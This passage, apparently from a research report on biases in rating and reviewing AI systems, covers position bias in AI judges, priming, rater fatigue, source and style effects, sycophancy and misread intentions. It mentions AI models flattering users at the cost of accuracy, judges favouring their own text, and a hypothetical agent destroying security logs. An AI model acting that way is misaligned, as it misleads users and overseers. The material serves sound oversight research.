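
The evidence is better for longer lists. In August 2009 the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange switched from ordering equally scored answers by age to ordering them at random. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used the change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when listed first than when its position was random. The advantage of being listed first grew with the number of answers. This result may not carry over to paid raters comparing two answers, because they are supposed to read both, whereas website visitors can stop after one good answer.

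### Position bias in AI judges

Evidence on AI judges is plentiful because a developer can present every pair in both orders. Mikhailov and colleagues did this for twelve models, using 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and five criteria for each pair. The table shows results for seven of these models.

| AI judge | Chose the first position in both orders | Chose the second position in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
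|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

In the remaining cases, the judge's verdict was a tie in one order but not the other. Swapping the answers changed nearly a third of Qwen3-32B's verdicts, even though it chose the two positions almost equally often. A developer who only counted wins for the first position would conclude that it had no bias.

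Stronger models were less affected by order, but they still favoured one position, and which one varied. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used 27,734 prompts that had no single correct answer and put the two replies in random order. GPT-5.1 chose the second reply 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. (The human labels in that dataset split almost exactly evenly, but this was guaranteed if the replies were shuffled after people had labelled them.) In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), the AI judge agreed with people 63.0% of the time when the answer they preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second.

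Order also affects AI judges that weigh arguments, as in a debate between AI systems. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal cases after reading both parties' arguments, then reversed the order of the parties. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model tended to favour the party that came first, while Claude Haiku and two Mistral models favoured the second. Most of these models are behind the best of late 2026, and the direction of the bias differed between them, so a developer has to measure position bias again for each new judge.

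Scoring answers one at a time does not entirely remove order effects. A rubric that lists the possible scores is in effect a multiple-choice question, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that models tend to favour scores at particular positions in the list. When models scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also changed the scores.

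### Random order, swapped positions and their costs

Randomising the order takes almost no effort. For human raters, it means shuffling which answer appears on the left and giving each rater the queue in a different sequence, as the makers of the Estonian dataset did. Neighbouring items can still cause errors in individual judgments, but those errors no longer favour a particular model or kind of answer. Developers should also record the order each rater saw, or they can't check for bias later.

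Testing an evaluator without randomising the order of the replies can make a poor one look excellent. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, in which the test always placed the preferred reply first. The evaluator had learned to favour the first reply and scored 95.2% after its second round of training. It would have scored 57.1% with the replies in random order.

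Swapping positions goes further, because the judge sees each pair in both orders and the position effect largely cancels. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesJudge* that a single order cannot separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a position. Swapping doubles the number of judgments, which is trivial for an AI judge but a substantial burden for people, who may also remember the pair. With several raters per item, a developer can show each order to half of them without collecting more judgments.

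Swapping also leaves fewer clear verdicts. The usual rule is to treat a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. In *WARP* (2026), which used this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 46% of comparisons. The same model gave consistent verdicts 87% of the time in PRIMEAPE, where many of the judgments concerned safety and people nearly always saw no difference. So the number of lost verdicts depends on the answers as well as the judge. If a developer averages the two orders instead, a real preference looks weaker. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B favoured its own product descriptions in 83% of the pairs it decided consistently, but in only 63% of all trials.

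Discarding verdicts that change when the order is swapped loses little useful information. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four AI judges matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs when their choice stayed the same after a swap, and on 47% to 51% when it changed, which is no better than chance. A developer can therefore use swaps to find the pairs that most need a human reviewer. The same paper describes simple classifiers trained to predict these reversals from a model's internal activity during a single judgment. This could save some of the second calls, but only for developers with access to the judge's internals.

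Xu and colleagues found that a few random orderings of the options were enough to reduce the error in rubric scores for most models. Agreement with human scores improved mainly for models with a strong bias, so a developer should measure the bias on a sample before running extra orderings on every item.

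## Priming and rater state: do background cues and mental fatigue sway judgment?

Numbers, question wording and neighbouring items can all change a rating, but raters have to read these to do their job. Some psychologists have made the bolder claim that a faint cue unrelated to the task, such as a flag in a photograph, can change people's attitudes or behaviour without their noticing, which they call priming. If they are right, designers have to worry about every logo and background image on a rating form. Psychologists also use "priming" for a much more modest effect that is well established.

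### Semantic priming

In semantic priming, reading a word speeds up the recognition of a related word. People who have just read "nurse" usually recognise "doctor" faster than people who have just read "cat". The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so thinking of one partly activates the other.

*Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) reports that the effect appeared in a test of 25,163 people in 19 languages, with some variation between languages. *Priming is consistent but different across languages* (Buchanan, 2024) reports results for individual word pairs from the same data. Each language had its own version of 1,000 word pairs, and 14,170 of the resulting 19,000 pairs (75%) showed priming. Only 32 of the 1,000 did so in every language, among them "dog" with "cat" and "garlic" with "onion". The average effect is therefore dependable,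 although many individual pairs are not.

Semantic priming changes how quickly people recognise a word, typically by a few hundredths of a second. Because it doesn't change what they think of an answer containing that word, a rating task doesn't need to guard against it.

### Flags, banknotes and hostile phrases

In social priming, the activated idea goes on to influence attitudes or behaviour. In a famous 1996 experiment, Bargh and colleagues reported that words related to old age made people walk more slowly. Two years later, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that people primed with the word "professor" did 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans".

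The two Many Labs projects tested several effects of this kind, along with a related claim about fonts.

| Cue | What it should have changed | Original d | Replication d | Participants in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flag in two of four photographs | Political views | 0.50 | 0.03 | 4,896 |
| Faint banknotes behind a form | Support for the existing social system | 0.80 | −0.02 | 6,333 |
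| Text on the orderliness of nature | Willingness to pursue a goal | 0.49 | −0.02 | 6,506 |
| "Consumers" instead of "individuals" | Trust that others will save water | 0.87 | 0.12 | 6,608 |
| Hard-to-read font | Correct answers to logic problems | 0.63 | −0.03 | 6,935 |

In the flag study, people guessed what time of day each photograph was taken, then answered eight political questions. The original researchers suggested that the effect might depend on how strongly participants felt American, or on whether they thought of the typical American as conservative. Klein and colleagues measured both and found that neither made a significant difference. The banknote study is closer to using a rating form, because the banknotes appeared behind ordinary questions about the participant's background. They had no effect either, even on people who did that task first.

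Many Labs 2 also failed to reproduce two other well-known priming effects. In one, words related to heat were supposed to strengthen belief in global warming. In the other, called moral cleansing, copying out a story about an unethical act was supposed to make cleaning products more appealing.

The "consumers" result is the only one in the table that Klein and colleagues could distinguish from zero in the original direction, but the groups' averages differed by 0.18 on a seven-point scale. The difference may also come from question wording rather than priming. Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), who defend much of this literature, point out in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* that "consume" is the opposite of "conserve", so the label may have hinted at the answer.

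Hostile priming is the most relevant case for people who review harmful content. Srull and Wyer reported in 1979 that people who had worked with hostile phrases then judged a man to be more hostile. If this carried over to AI oversight, a rater who had just read a violent prompt might find the next, harmless answer aggressive. A 2018 multi-lab study closely followed the 1979 method and found an effect of nearly zero. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues tried again at 29 laboratories in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, under conditions they had designed to favour the effect. They found no significant effect in either a close replication (d = 0.09, 2,123 people) or a version with changed methods (d = 0.05, 2,579 people).

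These estimates are less precise than those from Many Labs. The margin of error for the close replication extends to 0.22, so a small effect is still possible. Shuffling the queue, which guards against sequence effects, would also stop such an effect from consistently favouring one model.

### Who succeeded in replicating social priming

In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. They excluded studies that measured only whether a cue brought related ideas to mind (semantic priming). Only 12 of the 70 replications (17%) were significant in the original direction, and the average effect fell from d = 0.72 in the original studies to 0.14 in the replications.

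The best predictor of a successful replication was whether one of the original researchers took part. Replications with an original author succeeded in 12 of 18 cases, with an average d of 0.40. Independent teams succeeded in none of 52, with an average d of 0.002 and a margin of error of 0.03. If social priming did not exist, chance should still have produced about one significant result in the predicted direction among those 52.

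Original authors may know how to run the experiment properly, but they also have more reason to hope for a positive result, which may influence how they analyse or publish their data. Preregistration leaves less room for this because researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. That difference became uncertain once Mac Giolla and colleagues allowed for repeated tests of the same finding. They also found that results from the 52 independent teams varied almost no more than chance would predict. If the effect appeared under the right conditions, the results would probably have varied more, unless all 52 teams missed those conditions.

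### The font that was meant to improve reasoning

A 2007 font study suggested that a cue could improve judgment. Alter and colleagues gave 41 people logic problems in either a clear or a hard-to-read font. On two moderately difficult problems, people with the hard-to-read font got 64% right, compared with 42% for the others. The proposed explanation was that people take difficulty in reading as a sign that the task is hard, so they think more carefully. If this effect is reliable, showing an AI agent's riskier requests in a hard-to-read font might make reviewers more careful.

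Klein and colleagues used 10-point grey italics for the hard-to-read font. The original researchers had advised them to rely on English-speaking participants tested in a laboratory, since people at home could enlarge the text. The 2,580 participants who met those criteria solved an average of 1.10 problems with the hard-to-read font and 1.13 with the clear one. The effect was d = −0.03 both in this group and in the whole sample of 6,935, where the margin of error excluded any benefit above about 0.01. A hard-to-read font therefore makes reading less comfortable without measurably improving reasoning. The study does not rule out that other ways of slowing a reviewer down, such as requiring a written reason, could help.

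### The case for social priming

Defenders of priming can point to hundreds of published experiments with positive results. Weingarten and colleagues (2016) and Dai and colleagues (2023) each combined many of them and found a positive average effect. Dai and colleagues also applied several corrections for publication bias and concluded that priming is real. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no such correction is reliable when nobody knows how often researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one.

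The original studies in the review by Mac Giolla and colleagues were also small, with a median of 57 participants. If journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, studies of that size would average a d of about 0.6 even without a true effect. The originals' average of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that priming exists.

Baumeister and colleagues make a more interesting argument, that replications may fail because participants lack motivation. Weingarten and colleagues found larger effects in more motivated participants, which fits the idea that a prime activates a goal the person already cares about. Participants in multi-site replications are often not very engaged. Baumeister and colleagues reviewed 36 such projects in social psychology and found that teams frequently discarded 20% to 40% of their data, usually because people had failed attention checks or made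 too many errors. In several projects the manipulation itself had failed, meaning that the replicators' own check found no significant difference between the groups in the state it was supposed to produce. None of the complete failures involved live social interaction. Baumeister and colleagues also suspect that replicators have little incentive to run studies carefully, since a journal has often agreed to publish whatever they find.

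This could explain some failures, but Baumeister and colleagues concede that over a dozen multi-site projects have tested priming without a clear success. A paid rater working alone through a queue of AI answers is also much like the participants they describe as unengaged. So even if they are right about when priming works, designers have little reason to expect it in ordinary rating work. Priming could affect a reviewer with a strong personal stake in the outcome, though no multi-site study has shown this.

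### Does self-control run out?

A rater's mental fatigue is a separate question from background cues, because tiredness is not a faint cue and people clearly do get tired. In 1998, Baumeister and colleagues proposed a theory called ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Experimenters test this by giving one group a first task that requires self-control and another group an easier version, then comparing how the groups do on a second task.

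| Multi-lab test | Laboratories or samples | Participants | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2020 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

Hagger and colleagues reported the earliest of these tests in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*. The measured effect was indistinguishable from zero, and only two of the 23 laboratories found a significant effect. Baumeister and Vohs objected that the first task hardly involved self-control. In a response quoted by Discover magazine, they said they had agreed to the method for lack of a workable alternative and had not endorsed it as a definitive test.

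*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) used different tasks. Participants first did the Stroop task, in which people typically name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word, and then an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a sudden flash. The effect was significant (d = 0.10), and rose to 0.16 when the researchers excluded people who seemed to have answered at random. Baumeister and colleagues count this as one of only four clear multi-site successes in social psychology. However, with a d of 0.10, a random rested person would outperform a random depleted person only 53% of the time.

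Vohs, a leading researcher on ego depletion, then organised a test with tasks that specialists considered typical of the field, reported in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Twenty of the 36 laboratories had people cross out the letter "e" under easier or harder rules, then measured how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. The other 16 had people write a story, with or without awkward restrictions, then answer questions that called for careful estimates. Of all the outcome tasks, these estimates are probably the closest to scoring an AI answer. The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants and found a non-significant d of 0.06. With everyone included, d was 0.08 and significant, so the disagreement over whether the effect "replicated" is about a tiny effect either way.

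People who reported more fatigue showed a larger depletion effect, which its defenders take as a sign that the tasks were too mild for everyone else. But participants rated their fatigue after the second task, so those who struggled with it may have felt more tired because of that. The effect did not depend on people's questionnaire scores for general self-control or beliefs about willpower, so a developer could not use those scores to pick raters who resist depletion.

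Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made the first task much more demanding in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. Participants did the antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a go/no-go task, in which they had to respond quickly to some signals and not respond to others. This time the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35, with no detectable variation between samples. At that size, a rested person would outperform a depleted one about 59% of the time.

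The new result suggests that sustained effort does impair later performance, and that the earlier experiments were too short to show it. It does not establish that self-control is a resource that runs out, since ordinary mental fatigue would produce the same result. Defenders of the theory have also moved away from the idea that it runs out. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a first-person defence by one of the theory's researchers, describes people as conserving their remaining energy rather than exhausting it.

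A reviewer's shift of several hours resembles the 40-minute task more than the earlier, milder ones. But holding back a key press is more like approving nearly every action and stopping at the rare bad one than like judging which of two essays is more accurate, and lapses of attention over long periods of checking have their own research. No other team has yet repeated the 2025 experiment at many sites, and none of the four tests used AI answers.

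### Distressing work and what raters prefer

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that distressing work changes which replies raters prefer. Many annotators read about violence, abuse or self-harm, either in safety labelling or in the conversations they compare. The paper suggests that under prolonged strain they come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and delay practical advice. This would be more troublesome than the random errors fatigue might add, because it would favour one kind of answer. RLHF could then teach a model to answer distressed users in that style.

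Their argument that such a shift would survive averaging is simple arithmetic. Let p₀ be the probability that an unaffected rater picks the more comforting of two replies, f the share of labels from strained raters, and δ the amount by which strain raises that probability. Across all labels, the probability is

p = p₀ + fδ

If p₀ is 0.50, a fifth of the labels come from strained raters, and δ is 0.15, then p is 0.53. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of p more precise but would not move it closer to 0.50.

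A reward model turns the gap between two scores into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). It predicts 0.53 instead of 0.50 when the gap is 0.12 instead of 0. The last stage of training, in which a penalty of strength λ keeps the language model close to its starting point, can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, the extra gap multiplies the odds of the comforting reply, relative to the other one, by e^(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 for λ = 0.1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that their values for f and δ are only illustrations.

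Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material may make correlated judgments. In one example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide only as much independent information as 48 separate raters. The correlation does not add to the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure. Agreement checks would not reveal a shared shift, because raters who have shifted together still agree with each other.

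This shows what would happen if δ were not zero. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from preference raters. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they do not know how often moderators also compare AI answers. The direction of the proposed shift is uncertain too. They derive it from research on attachment and on mood as a source of information, but a tired rater might just as easily lose patience with a long, consoling reply. The ego depletion experiments don't show which way preferences would shift because they measured only performance.

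Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating replies grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires records of who rated what and when, which only developers and their contractors hold. For outsiders, they propose an audit of finished models that collects at least five replies to each of 200 prompts and checks whether the validating style is concentrated in replies about grief, abuse or loneliness. Such a pattern could also come from a company's deliberate design choices or from other training data, so the audit could detect the style but not trace it to strained raters.

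### Interface cues and breaks

Designers can choose background images, colours and fonts for legibility without considering priming. They should be more careful with anything that gives the rater relevant information, such as a suggested score or a label naming an answer's author. The banknote study doesn't show that such cues are harmless, because banknotes behind a form carry no information about the questions on it.

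The case for breaks is stronger, but it does not support any particular schedule. None of the multi-lab tests compared people who had taken a break with people who hadn't. The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory, which Baumeister and colleagues cite, comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero over a session and recovered after a break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last in a session, which could explain much of the drop.

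Developers can avoid that problem by shuffling the queue so that hard items are no more common late in a shift. They can then compare each rater's accuracy early and late. They would need roughly 3,400 independent judgments from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 72%. If accuracy falls, they can randomly assign different break schedules and see which helps.

Limits on distressing material are worthwhile because they protect the people who read it, whatever the effect on the data. A developer who already rotates staff between safety labelling and ordinary comparisons could test whether safety work makes raters choose comforting replies more often, without exposing anyone to more distressing material. The developer would randomise the order of the rotation and compare raters' choices before and after a block of safety work.

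## Source, style and assumed intentions: judging the author instead of the content

Raters can reasonably treat the name of an answer's author as a clue to its quality, unlike a background picture. They can also take clues from how the answer is written. Reviewers who read an AI agent's log may form a view of the agent's intentions. Raters and reviewers who do this are judging the author, at least in part, although the developer asked them about the text or the action.

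### The same words under another name

In 1936 Lorge and Curtiss asked people how much they agreed with various quotations, one of which praised "a little rebellion, now and then". People agreed with it more when they were told it came from Thomas Jefferson than when they were told it came from Lenin. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues credited a quotation to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden and asked 6,325 people how much they agreed with it. The effect was d = 0.32, so a random person who saw Washington's name would agree more strongly than a random person who saw bin Laden's about 59% of the time.

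Only 47% of the 36 samples showed a significant effect, partly because most samples were small, but the effect also varied between sites. Real differences between sites accounted for about half of the observed variance, which was unusual in that project except for the very largest effects. The effect was stronger in American samples, probably because Americans have stronger feelings about both men. The size of a label's effect therefore depends on what raters think of the source, so we can't use 0.32 to estimate the effect of a company's name on a rating form.

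Solomon Asch objected to the original experiment in 1948 on the grounds that a name can change what a sentence means. "Rebellion" from Jefferson suggests political agitation, and from Lenin it suggests a bloody revolution, so a person could consistently agree with one and not the other. This is a good objection for political slogans. It has less force for most AI answers, since a boiling point is right or wrong whoever supplies it. A rater may still have good reason to expect more from a model with a strong reputation, but the developer already knows the reputation and is paying for a judgment of this particular answer. (Telling a reviewer that a verdict came from an AI system raises a separate problem, deference, which the next section covers.)

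### Repeated claims seem truer

People also treat familiarity as a clue to truth. In the usual experiment, participants read some statements while doing an unrelated task, then rate the truth of a mix of old and new ones. They tend to rate the old ones as truer, a tendency psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Neither Many Labs project tested it, but other researchers have run large preregistered studies of it.

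Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had British participants sort unfamiliar trivia statements by topic, then rate the truth of repeated and new statements immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. A journal had reviewed the plan before they collected data. Among the 567 people they analysed, repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. The difference appeared at all four delays but shrank over time.

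In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) found a smaller effect with 296 American adults. On a six-point scale, repetition raised the average rating of false trivia from 2.80 to 2.95 and that of conspiracy theories from 2.83 to 2.91. They report effect sizes of 0.26 and 0.18, but they divide the average change by the spread of people's changes in rating. Dividing by the spread of the ratings, as is usual for d, gives about 0.16 and 0.08.

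*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest estimate, combining 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for the inflated results of small studies, the average effect was 0.37 in Hedges' g, which is d with a small adjustment for sample size. The true effect has an estimated standard deviation of about 0.45 across experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any one setting.

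The size of the effect depends on what people do when they first read a statement. It was 0.47 when they just read it and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, but 0.10, indistinguishable from zero, when they judged its truth straight away. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but cues that marked particular statements as false reversed the effect on average.

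These results are fairly reassuring for raters who check facts, because they judge truth on first reading anyway. A rater who first reads a batch of answers for tone and checks the facts later is more exposed, and so is a debate judge who sees one side repeat the same claim in every turn. Both are inferences from experiments with trivia and headlines. The remedy is to ask about accuracy first, which takes a developer no extra work. Its protection may not last, though, since Ye and colleagues cite research in which it faded after about two days.

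Believing repeated claims is sometimes reasonable. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which it makes beliefs more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. A second, independent report is evidence, but ten answers from one model that contain the same false date are closer to one report than to ten. A rater who sees them over an afternoon may overlook this.

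Raters also differ in how much repetition sways them. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* reports two experiments, with 108,600 truth judgments over about a month, in which these differences were stable. Raters could therefore in principle be screened for this bias, unlike for anchoring, though changing the order of the questions is easier.

### Confident answers hide their errors

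*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the study AI researchers usually cite for the effect of confident wording. It first examined what a single quality score measures. One group of crowdworkers scored AI answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked, and another marked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request or getting a fact wrong. Refusals lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they are harder to spot than refusals.

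Hosking and his co-authors then varied the style. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Since a change of style might change the real number of errors, they carefully checked 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. Complex language had no such effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, although the cautious answers actually contained fewer.

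The researchers' own checks are not a perfect standard, because they knew the hypothesis. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weak. Llama 2, the only model they knew had received this training on a large scale, sounded more assertive than other models of the same quality, but it also differed from them in many other ways. The finding about missed errors is stronger because the researchers deliberately varied the wording, but it comes from one team and from models that are now very old.

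### Length and formatting

Longer answers tend to get higher ratings. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people from PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent raters. They compared answers to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between questions could not distort the result. Participants had said beforehand that factual accuracy and helpfulness mattered most to them. But length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with their ratings as the text measures the researchers had designed to match the stated priorities.

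This does not prove that people ignored the facts. A program that scores "factuality" by a text's surface features is crude and may miss qualities that a rater sees. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people who cared more about a quality did favour the models that others thought had it. The data are also observational, so longer answers may have been rated higher because they contained more information.

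Length is a fair sign of quality when the extra words answer the question. A reply that covers all three parts of a request should be rated higher than one that covers a single part, and a beginner may need steps that an expert would skip. The typical PRISM answer had only 57 words, so there was often something useful to add. The preference for longer answers is also partly genuine. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

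Length is a poor sign of accuracy. If each factual claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. Extra words that restate a point add nothing, and may even make the point seem truer. A developer can separate the two by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether its score rises. (A later section deals with statistical corrections for length.)

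Formatting can influence which answer people prefer, even when they consider the answers equally accurate. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed about equally often with notes written by people and notes written by an AI system. But they chose the AI significantly more often as the annotator they preferred overall, and mentioned its consistency, clarity and accessible formatting. The advantage was modest, since fewer than half picked the AI outright. Clear formatting helps readers, and it does harm only if a developer mistakes the preference for a judgment of accuracy.

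### Answers that agree with the rater

Some of the best recent evidence concerns sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, in which people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that did not flatter them. The same project found that the flattering answers could harm people's judgment.

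In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether more flattery brings more approval. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic versions were told to validate the user mildly or strongly, and the baseline had no special instructions. They first ran the versions through standard tests, including one in which a simulated user keeps pushing for a wrong answer.

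| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 got feedback from one on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. The sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on any of these measures. People's final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used.

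With only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a modest advantage for strong flattery. The baseline also agreed with users most of the time already, so strong flattery may have had little approval left to gain. It is less clear why people disliked the objective version. It was told to point out faults and hold its position, and it may have seemed cold even though it was also told to stay respectful. To find out whether raters punish disagreement or coldness, a developer would need to test a version that disagrees warmly, which Naveed and Fain did not include.

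Either way, satisfaction scores from the people in the conversation are risky training data, because the version that kept to its correct answers got the lowest scores. A rater with no stake in the dispute should have less reason to reward flattery, although neither project tested this.

### What AI judges like

Replacing the human rater with a model removes the wish to be flattered, but much of the preference for style remains. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which automatic evaluators and reward models favoured longer answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared human and AI annotators on the same 10,000 or so items from a public dataset. Both favoured answers that were well formatted, wordy, confident and factually correct, and the AI annotator favoured these traits more strongly. One suggested explanation is that it follows simpler rules than people do. The AI annotator was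 a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence of how strong these preferences are in current judges. In Tripathi and colleagues' experiment, rewriting a losing answer to be wordier or more assertive often made it win, which suggests that the style itself can cause the preference.

AI judges can also favour their own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that some models could tell their own summaries from those written by people or other models, and that training a model to recognise its own text more reliably made it favour that text more. A high win rate alone does not show this bias, since Llama 3.1 70B, which favoured its own product descriptions, might have written better ones. To measure the bias, a developer needs to compare the judge's preference for its own work with an outside standard, such as known correct answers or the verdicts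 of people who don't know who wrote what. Using a judge from another company avoids the most direct form of the problem, but it helps less if the two models write in much the same way.

### Three large effects about people

In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues found some of the largest effects in experiments on how people explain others' behaviour or predict their choices.

| Effect | Difference between the groups | Original d | Replication d | Sites with a significant effect |
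|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence bias | A writer had to argue for or against the death penalty | 2.47 in the US, 0.74 in Japan | 1.82 | 100% |
| Side-effect effect | A foreseen side effect was harmful or helpful | 1.45 | 1.75 | 95% |
| False consensus, supermarket story | Participants chose the first or second option | 0.99 | 1.18 | 100% |
| False consensus, traffic ticket | Participants chose the first or second option | 0.80 | 0.95 | 93% |

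Judged by size and consistency, these effects deserve more attention than most of the biases emphasized in the AI proposals described earlier. But all the participants in Many Labs 2 were judging or predicting human beings, so the claims below about AI models, incidents and guidelines are inferences.

### Taking a role for a belief

Correspondence bias is the tendency to explain what people do by their character or opinions even when the situation explains it. In the replication, 7,197 participants read a student's essay on the death penalty, then learned that the student had been assigned the position. On a scale from 1 (against) to 15 (in favour), their estimates of the student's real attitude averaged 10.98 when the essay was in favour and 4.45 when it was against. The analysis allowed for how constrained participants thought the student was.

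A gap of six and a half points seems hard to justify, even though a forceful essay may be weak evidence that its author has some sympathy for the assigned side. Miyamoto and Kitayama originally found a much weaker effect in Japan than in the United States, but in the replication it was about equally strong in Western, industrialised countries (1.81) and elsewhere (1.84). The effect was stronger among participants who found the essay more persuasive.

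People who review AI systems often read text that a model was told to write, such as a ruthless executive's lines in a role play or an argument that AI should escape human control. A reviewer who knows about the instruction may still conclude that the text expresses what the model wants. If the effect of persuasiveness carries over, reviewers will make this mistake more often with models that write better. They may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real warning sign as role play. The essay experiment does not show how to tell the two apart.

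A reviewer can borrow the experiment's design by telling the model to argue the opposite side. If the second text is equally forceful, the first is evidence of skill and obedience, and hardly evidence of a goal. If the model resists one assignment but not the other, or stays in the role after the instruction has ended, the reviewer has reason to investigate. Debates between AI systems already include this control because the judge sees both assigned sides. A judge may wrongly take both debaters as sincere without favouring either.

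### Reading intention into harm

Joshua Knobe described the side-effect effect in 2003. In his best-known story, a company chairman approves a plan to raise profits after hearing that it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the environmental effect. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". In the original study, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally.

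Klein and colleagues asked 7,982 people to rate the intention on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. The gap was wider for blame and praise, at 6.03 and 2.54 (d = 2.42). Knobe and others have argued that moral judgment is simply part of what people mean by "intentionally", in which case the participants made no mistake. But an incident reviewer who uses the word this way could mislead a developer who takes it as a description of the agent's goal.

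Suppose an AI agent deletes old files to free disk space and destroys the security logs among them. A reviewer who has seen the damage may call it deliberate sabotage. If the same command had removed a hidden virus instead, probably nobody would say the agent meant to do it. The label matters because sabotage calls for an investigation of the model's training, while careless deletion may only call for tighter permissions. The analogy is imperfect because Knobe's chairman knew what would happen, and a reviewer often has to work out whether an agent did.

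An incident form can replace the word "intentional" with separate questions about the parts of that judgment. Did the outcome appear in the agent's record before the agent acted? Did the outcome help the agent with its task? Did the agent take extra steps to bring the outcome about, or to hide it? How much damage followed? A second reviewer could answer the first three from a log that stops just before the damage becomes known. If the two reviewers disagree, the first may have been influenced by knowing about the harm, though in a single case they may just differ in judgment.

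### Assuming that others would agree

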